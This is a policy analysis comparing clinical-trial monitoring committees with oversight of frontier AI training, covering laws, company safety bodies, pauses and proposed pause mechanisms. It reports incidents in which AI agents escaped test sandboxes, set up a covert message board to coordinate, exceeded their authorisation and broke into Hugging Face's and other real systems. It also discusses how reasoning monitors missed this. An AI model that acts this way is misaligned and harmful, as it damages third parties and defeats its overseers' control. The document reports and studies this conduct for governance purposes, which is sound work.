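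| Publishing disagreement | No duty, but CTTI advises the sponsor to tell regulators | No duty, but staff can request a summary | No duty in OpenAI's framework | Comments in Anthropic's annual public report |

The two outside bodies have more power than a monitoring committee but less information. Employees at both AI companies produce the results and write the reports, so the overseers can't make much use of their right to halt a release unless the people they oversee tell them that something is wrong.

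Like trial committees, these bodies have no duty to publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a public outlet (Anthropic, 2026).

Written policies also don't show whether people use these powers, or whether the staff needed to carry them out are still there. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reading the *Preparedness Framework* would not reveal which account is correct.

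### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law makes their voluntary promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but sets no minimum for what they must promise. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from an American advocacy group for AI regulation, identifies three states with such laws and argues that none guarantees an adequate framework.

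A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less in the document the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while saying that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high. A model within acceptable limits "may be approved for continued development", but the new framework does not repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. Not For Private Gain sees this as a retreat. OpenAI says its internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires, which is a fair reason to have two documents. But the promise most relevant to an unexpected capability during training is in the document that California is less likely to enforce.

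SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

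These deadlines are about as short as the 7 and 15 days for reporting unexpected drug reactions, but they start from different events. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 involve actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model can break into well-protected systems does not count as an incident. A drug company, however, must report worrying results from animal or laboratory studies even if no one has been hurt. The nearest Californian equivalent is a summary of the risks from models in internal use. Large developers normally send this to the state every three months, which is long enough to train a model well past a surprising result.

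Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The code requires more preparation than the American laws for capabilities that have not yet appeared. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. To meet the code, OpenAI updates its safety report on a model if there are reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training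 has materially changed what the model can do. It also checks every six months whether an update is due, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At the 2026 pace of model releases, that exception could apply quite often.

Staff may be a quicker source of warning than official reports. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. A worried tester can therefore reach the board without going through a manager, though not quickly. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about concerns over serious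 risks. New York's act has no comparable protections of its own.

### Who outside a company can order it to stop

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Restricting market access resembles a clinical hold, but it works best on models already in use in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches. If it covers a model still in training, the Commission could keep the finished product out of Europe but could not order the training to stop.

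The US federal government has been stopping model releases without a law setting out how it should do so. ARI writes that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Such intervention can be fast, but it is a poor substitute for a clinical hold, which the FDA must give reasons for. Without published criteria, developers can't know in advance which results to report to the government, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was held back because it was dangerous.

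Members of Congress have proposed to put this on a legal footing. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the publication Transformer compared three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up official testing and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what happens when the government does nothing:

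- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a model would stay unreleased until the regulator cleared it.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would let the government block a model but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

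The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with an unexpected capability during training, because evaluators inside a company could see a result before its executives decided how to present it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come too late if a model caused harm while the company was still testing it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic replaced its policy and an OpenAI model first reached a Critical threshold within a shorter period than that.

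ARI proposes an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release. Senior officials could issue an order that took effect at once and lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. A three-day order would give testers time to repeat an alarming result. But a test score measures what a model can do, so even one far above forecast would not show that harm was imminent. The government might therefore have to let work resume just as it was beginning to understand the result.

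## How capability surprises reached decision-makers at AI developers in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and both paused part of their training. Most of what outsiders know about who noticed, whom they told and who decided comes from the companies' own reports, which cover the models' behaviour in far more detail than what staff did. The most detailed record is of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company connected its agents to the attack.

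### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tests how well its unreleased models can find and exploit security flaws. In one test, ExploitGym, AI agents attack software inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents could still download software packages through an internal server. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the agents used this server as a message board and as a way out of the sandbox.

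The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach, although the agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In its shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone the team told.

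On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. But the staff on call advised that stopping the test "was not required".

OpenAI gave no reason in its account of that day. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so an alert that they were doing so may have looked like the test working, much as a death in a heart trial looks like an ordinary outcome.

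The server failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared password that the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to the server's maker. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although staff had seen the board in May and June.

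Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on 8 July, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Sign or event | Who knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the network | On-call staff | They advise that the test need not stop |
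| 5 July | Agents have taken control of the server | Incident responders and their leaders | They take the server offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests restart | OpenAI | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
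| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of the server's credentials | Incident responders | They begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff connect the agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym entirely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible about 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the on-call decision. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days after the on-call decision. Once staff understood what had happened, OpenAI told the public within a day.

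Detection worked fairly well, since people or security tools noticed the agents' activity in May, June and July. In May the information apparently did not reach anyone who acted on it. In June it reached people who could have had the test stopped, but they misjudged it. The responders on 5 July acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a server fault. They fixed the flaw they had found without establishing what else the models could do with a server like that, and the agents found other flaws within a day.

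OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack, which it and Hugging Face had been investigating separately. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's server.

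OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to decide to do so. It reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found another checkpoint still in use and shut that down too. A trial sponsor normally knows which patients are taking its drug, but a developer with many copies of a model in its research systems may need to search for those copies.

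### OpenAI's explanation and the limits of the outside review

OpenAI's main explanation is that such behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it took expertise from several teams. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is probably a little generous because it improved its monitoring methods using lessons from the incident.

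The company was less certain how much to blame itself. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it pages don't answer. Under another new rule, staff should pause unless they can show that an alert is false. This rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe enough, because the staff on call had already established that the activity was real.

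A pause on 27 June might well have failed to prevent the attack, however, if OpenAI had then restarted its cybersecurity tests on the same terms. The company did in effect pause the tests from 5 to 7 July, while it repaired the server, and the attack still followed.

The only independent investigation did not examine these decisions. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune (2026). Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation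 and its planned remedies.

OpenAI gave the outside reviewers more than a thousand complete transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and decided.

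A regulator might not have heard about the May and June events either. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, and The Next Web noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European reporting rules may not cover such a model.

### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt the company's releases. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and that the committee would oversee the review of the incident. A week later it added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group.

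All of these briefings came after the break-in. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in its annual report what it told the committee about the earlier incidents and what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the break-in.

Even if the committee had known, its power to halt releases would have helped little, because OpenAI never intended to release this model.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had made two formal requests for delay. He added that the committee had asked questions or requested more data before its final review on many other occasions, and that this had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

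This is court testimony from the person best placed to know, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays happened. But the models involved and the dates, reasons and length of the delays are not public. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays that caused them little trouble. It is also unclear whether the committee was responding to an unexpected result or to gaps in a routine report before a planned release.

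The informal delays may be the more useful part of the testimony. A trial committee also does much of its work by asking for another analysis, and a company may accept such a request more easily than a formal recommendation to stop. But a committee can ask for more data only after somebody has sent it the first set. Kolter's committee had only four members when Fortune (2025) published an interview in which he described its remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

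### The Astra finding and OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI reacted much faster to Astra's test results, reaching a decision within days and making it public within about a day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI also told the US government, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

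This surprise was easier to escalate than the message board had been because OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance, its testers were looking for that ability, and its policy set out who should receive the results. The company also acted before it had proof, pausing the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements as soon as it could not rule out the danger. It did not announce that the model had reached the threshold until 1 September.

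The better-known two-week pause in reinforcement learning seems to have been prompted by the Hugging Face incident rather than by Astra. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had already paused. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On 5 August an OpenAI engineer, Michael Dalton, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later confirmed that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems.

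OpenAI was less clear at the time. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the company had been working on some of the safeguards before the break-in. But the order of events suggests that OpenAI stopped the training because of harm to another company, and that the alarming test results mainly led it to restrict work on one model.

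OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer, and restarted it on 28 August, about three weeks after the Astra finding. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. In its three posts about the pause and Astra, OpenAI uses only "we" and does not name the person or group that ordered the pause or approved the restart. This is like announcing that dosing in a clinical trial has resumed without saying who reviewed the data.

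Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the slowdown kept the company's promise to act if capabilities outran safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed it and argued that it should last long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, was more guarded in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He thought the effort was legitimate, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's alignment internally.

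Freedman also argued that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. The company's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left. The possibility of resignations gives staff some influence outside written policy, but a company can lose the people most able to recognise a problem before it acts.

This was at least OpenAI's first slowdown on this scale. Forlini called it the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. But according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed on 20 July that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub.

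In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The problem this time was the model's behaviour rather than a new ability. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one version did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

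OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Their warning reached people who could act on it, and they acted before the release. It was less certain that staff could count on the same response in future. On 31 October, Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Altman over the firing of safety researchers, asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

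### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In its first major response of the year, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it would not make the model public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only a closed group of partners received access, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

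Before letting its own staff use Mythos widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. This put a planned stop between testing and use, like the one between doses in a first-in-human trial. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. A one-day review would also have missed the danger in the Rennes drug trial. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on a network were hard to test in a short time.

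The original restriction was short-lived. On 28 May, about seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release models with similar abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

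In June, the US government used an emergency export control order to make Anthropic take Mythos and a companion model offline, citing national security, SiliconANGLE reported. Within the previous three months, Anthropic had restricted Mythos itself, choosing its partners and setting conditions for wider access. The government overruled those decisions without needing a company committee to agree.

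Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first letting the UK institute test it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company did not publicly explain why. The institute had caught a Mythos model misbehaving only a month before, so Anthropic went without an outside check that had recently proved useful.

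### Anthropic's pauses

That earlier discovery was one of several incidents behind Anthropic's training pause. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had connected the models to the internet. On 4 August the UK institute reported a fourth case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions after the institute's testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic describes these events in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

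Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models after the first three incidents, and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, does not say when the training pause began or who ordered it.

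The missing date matters because Anthropic said on 14 August, according to Axios, that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report. The training pause was already in force by then if it began after 30 July, lasted at least three weeks and was over by 31 August. The company may have meant only that its policy did not oblige it to pause, but the public still heard that a pause was unnecessary about two weeks before hearing that there had been one.

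Anthropic attributed the incidents to "motivated reasoning" by Mythos 5. The model kept treating its environment as a simulation after finding evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions to complete its task. The company has since built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

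Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses at both companies "a good first step". Adler wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions", and thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Gizmodo was more suspicious, and suggested that companies could present themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative. Anthropic responded that it supported an industry-wide mechanism for slowing development, provided it was lawful, verifiable and effective.

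Some of the pressure came from employees. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create a way to slow advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The letter could hardly have caused all of them, since staff at OpenAI had begun stopping work as soon as they discovered the break-in, but it may have made the pauses easier to announce.

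Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

This answers part of Adler's criticism, because the company slowed down before something went wrong. However, in a response published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This weakens the case for the delay as a way to slow AI more than as a way to make one company safer, because six weeks of security work could still prevent a break-in.

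### Undisclosed surprises and untested pauses

The cases above are those that companies chose to disclose or outsiders discovered. Hugging Face found and announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. If a surprising ability caused no damage outside a company, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Many more such events appear to have occurred. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies and has called for companies to log them and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". Not all of these incidents would count as capability surprises, and nobody outside the companies knows how many reached senior managers.

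Voluntary reports can help, but readers have to trust the company's choice of what to include. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, was somewhat encouraged by how much Anthropic revealed in its August risk report, assuming the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't check that assumption from the report alone.

Nobody can therefore calculate what share of surprises reach the people who can pause the work. OpenAI's handling of Astra may be typical and the message board an unusual failure, or the reverse may be true. The disclosed cases are also skewed towards cybersecurity, where an intrusion leaves records in somebody else's systems. An unexpected skill in biology or persuasion might leave much less evidence.

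We also can't know what would have happened without the pauses, because there is no comparison case in which OpenAI kept training in August under the old rules. The companies changed their monitoring, security and training methods at about the same time, so if fewer incidents followed, the pause might have been the cause, or the new controls might have worked just as well without it. An increase in incidents wouldn't prove that pausing had failed either, since the models were becoming more capable and the companies were looking harder for problems.

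## Which features of trial monitoring could transfer to AI development

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for pausing AI work after an alarming test result. These draw on nuclear safety, banking, aviation and military intelligence, but none appears to use a data monitoring committee as its model. The closest match is a table row in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials. The row lists data and safety monitoring boards among the independent bodies in drug development and marks the AI equivalent "Not a standard". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older ways of checking or stopping a decision, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the factory. Its list includes registering a trial's aims in advance, but not data monitoring committees.

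### Existing designs for pausing AI work

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that if testing reveals a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, its developer should pause training of that model and any similar ones, and competitors should do the same once they hear. The developer would then contain the model, work out why it had failed the test and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the model met a safety threshold. The pause would also cover new releases, the publication of related research, and customers' access to similar models already on sale. This goes much further than stopping a clinical trial, which normally leaves other companies free to test similar drugs.

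The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme does not define "sufficiently dangerous", so people who accept the principle could still dispute whether any given capability warrants a pause.

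*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report dangers confidentially to government, to one another and to independent experts. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as plans for the next training run. The others would learn about risks and safeguards, and a developer would receive reports only if it also submitted them. The reports would cover near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, so developers would report a surprising test result even if nobody had been hurt. The plan does not give anyone the power to pause development or deployment.

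*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff would then have about an hour to justify the halt in writing. If the threat was credible, the case would reach a board of technical experts and a senior official within several more hours. The board could also order a halt itself. Training could restart only if the staff presented a safety case and a supermajority of the board accepted it.

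This board is the closest equivalent to a monitoring committee in these designs, though it would have binding power and belongs to a project that doesn't exist. Letting any employee stop a run also creates a risk of sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a risk team quickly reviews the request.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposed an early-warning unit for the whole industry, modelled on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Developers and outside testers would send reports to a government coordinator, which would pass them to specialist groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and model theft. Each group would have a response plan ready. The coordinator could notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models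 within a few weeks. A trial committee normally sees only one trial, so it lacks this wider view.

### The developer sees the results first

Blinding protects a trial from bias by keeping the results from the sponsor. An AI developer sees its test results first, so the greater danger is that nobody else hears about them.

Staff may stay silent in this way without being dishonest. They might rerun a test with different tools and keep the lower score, or convince themselves that they had expected the higher one. They might put off a test because they suspect what it will show. Or they might see something strange and not understand what it means, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

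Drug companies have fewer opportunities than AI developers to stay silent about their tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the drug regulator sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. A trial is also hard to hide, because the company has to register the drug with the regulator and work with hospitals and outside scientists. By contrast, two employees can test an AI model in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

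A committee monitoring AI development should receive every result, including unremarkable ones, because otherwise it would depend on the developer to decide which results are alarming. It should also receive a list of tests that staff started but abandoned. Reports should arrive on a fixed schedule so that the committee notices if one is missing and can ask for it.

Blinding has a use in AI development, but it should apply to the test tasks instead of the scores. If engineers can see the tasks, they may train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. Someone outside the company should keep a set of new tasks secret from the engineers. Where grading requires judgement, the graders should also not know which version of the model produced the answers.

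### Appointment, pay and access to results

Appointing a trial's monitoring committee independently keeps people with a stake in the trial from judging its results, but in practice the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. This is tolerable in medicine partly because most members have another job and don't depend on one company's fee. An organisation that specialises in testing advanced AI models has few possible clients, so offending one could cost it much of its income.

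Independent appointment and pay can transfer to AI development, but in a stricter form than most trials use. Someone other than the developer should choose the committee's members, and no single developer should be able to dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the people who check them. No contributor could supply more than 20% of that body's own budget, so it would need at least five contributors. They also cite NASA's rule for software that could kill astronauts, under which the checkers must have their own technical team, managers and budget.

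The independent statistician's role is the easiest to copy, because an early version already exists. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

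This kind of access greatly affects how much a tester can learn. Mehta suggests counting one hour of testing with full access to a model's internal workings as five hours of sending it questions from outside. That ratio is only a placeholder. Still, an outside tester who can't see which tools a model had, or which version staff tested, will struggle to explain a sudden jump in capability.

In the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

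The complaint about authority would apply equally to a trial's independent statistician, who only supplies evidence for the committee to judge. METR has no such committee to report to. If one existed, it should receive METR's findings before Anthropic redacts anything. The social ties would also matter less if people without such ties judged the findings.

### The charter and its boundaries

A trial's charter stops people from changing the rules once they have seen the results. It works best when they know beforehand what to measure, such as deaths or heart attacks. Nobody can list every AI ability that might surprise them, so an AI charter should mainly specify who is told about a strange result, how quickly, and whether work continues in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that companies have explicit plans for an event such as "the next training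 run ends up more capable than expected".

The charter should also contain forecasts. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from US aircraft certification, a developer would need a regulator's permission before a large training run and would include in its application estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. Comparing the estimates with tests of the checkpoints would show how predictable the run was. A developer could do this now without a regulator by giving its forecasts to an outside analyst.

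Developers would also need to decide in advance how often the committee receives reports. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a list, and whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set amount. OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a run raised effective compute eightfold, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and each of the others only one.

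The charter transfers well only if the developer cannot rewrite it alone during a training run. AI companies have not met this condition so far.

Stopping boundaries transfer less completely. They limit false alarms, which an AI developer that tests every week also needs to do. But in a trial, the boundary applies to an outcome that matters in itself. Carpenter and Ezell see "deep ambiguity" about the harms of frontier AI. With a drug, they note, regulators usually know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have standard ways of estimating how likely it is. For an AI model, a boundary can show that a score is too far above forecast to be luck, but not how likely the model is to hurt anyone.

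Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold for pausing, because an industry-wide pause is so disruptive, but they also wanted it never to miss a dangerous model. One threshold can't do both. A charter could instead set a low threshold for a short pause by one company and a much higher one for a long or shared pause, based on how disruptive each would be. Thresholds are therefore useful for deciding when to pause and investigate, but a committee has to decide what to do next.

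### Private discussion and advice that requires an answer

Trial committees hold closed sessions to keep unblinded results from the sponsor and to let members speak freely. Only the second reason applies to AI, so a model's test scores can circulate inside the company. The committee should still question the engineers and executives and then ask them to leave, because members may hesitate to criticise a company in front of its staff. Without this rule, a sponsor may sit in on private discussions, as the US heart institute has habitually done with its boards.

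A trial monitoring committee only advises the sponsor. A similar arrangement makes sense for AI, since an outside panel can't run a company. But an AI developer can ignore advice more easily than a sponsor can, because the developer has seen the same results as its advisers and usually has no regulator to overrule it.

Requiring the company to respond to recommendations would partly make up for this. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a similar requirement involving the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. In AI development, a named executive should respond by a fixed deadline, and the pause should continue until they do. Otherwise, the company could ignore the advice by delaying its response.

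Somebody above the executives should also see the advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers and found that only three had board-level risk oversight and only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. At most of the others, the chief executive might reject the advice without anyone above them reading it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues usefully suggest measuring whether such a system works by counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. They prefer this to counting stops, because many stops could mean either careful oversight or careless engineering. The committee's advisory role transfers to AI development, provided that work stays on hold until the company responds.

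### A regulator that can enforce a stop

Besides its power to halt a trial, the FDA has influence over companies that have done nothing wrong. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company will need approval for its future products, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers release new models even more often than drug companies release new drugs, so a regulator that had to approve each model would have the same influence over them.

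Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a regulator would know which companies to monitor. Identifying which models to monitor would be much harder, because a drug is one molecule, whereas a developer may have dozens of versions of a model, some used only by its own staff.

When a trial stops, patients stop taking the drug, but when a developer pauses training, staff or other AI agents may continue to use the last checkpoint, which still has its new ability. A stop order for AI would therefore also have to cover existing copies of the model and the tools they can reach.

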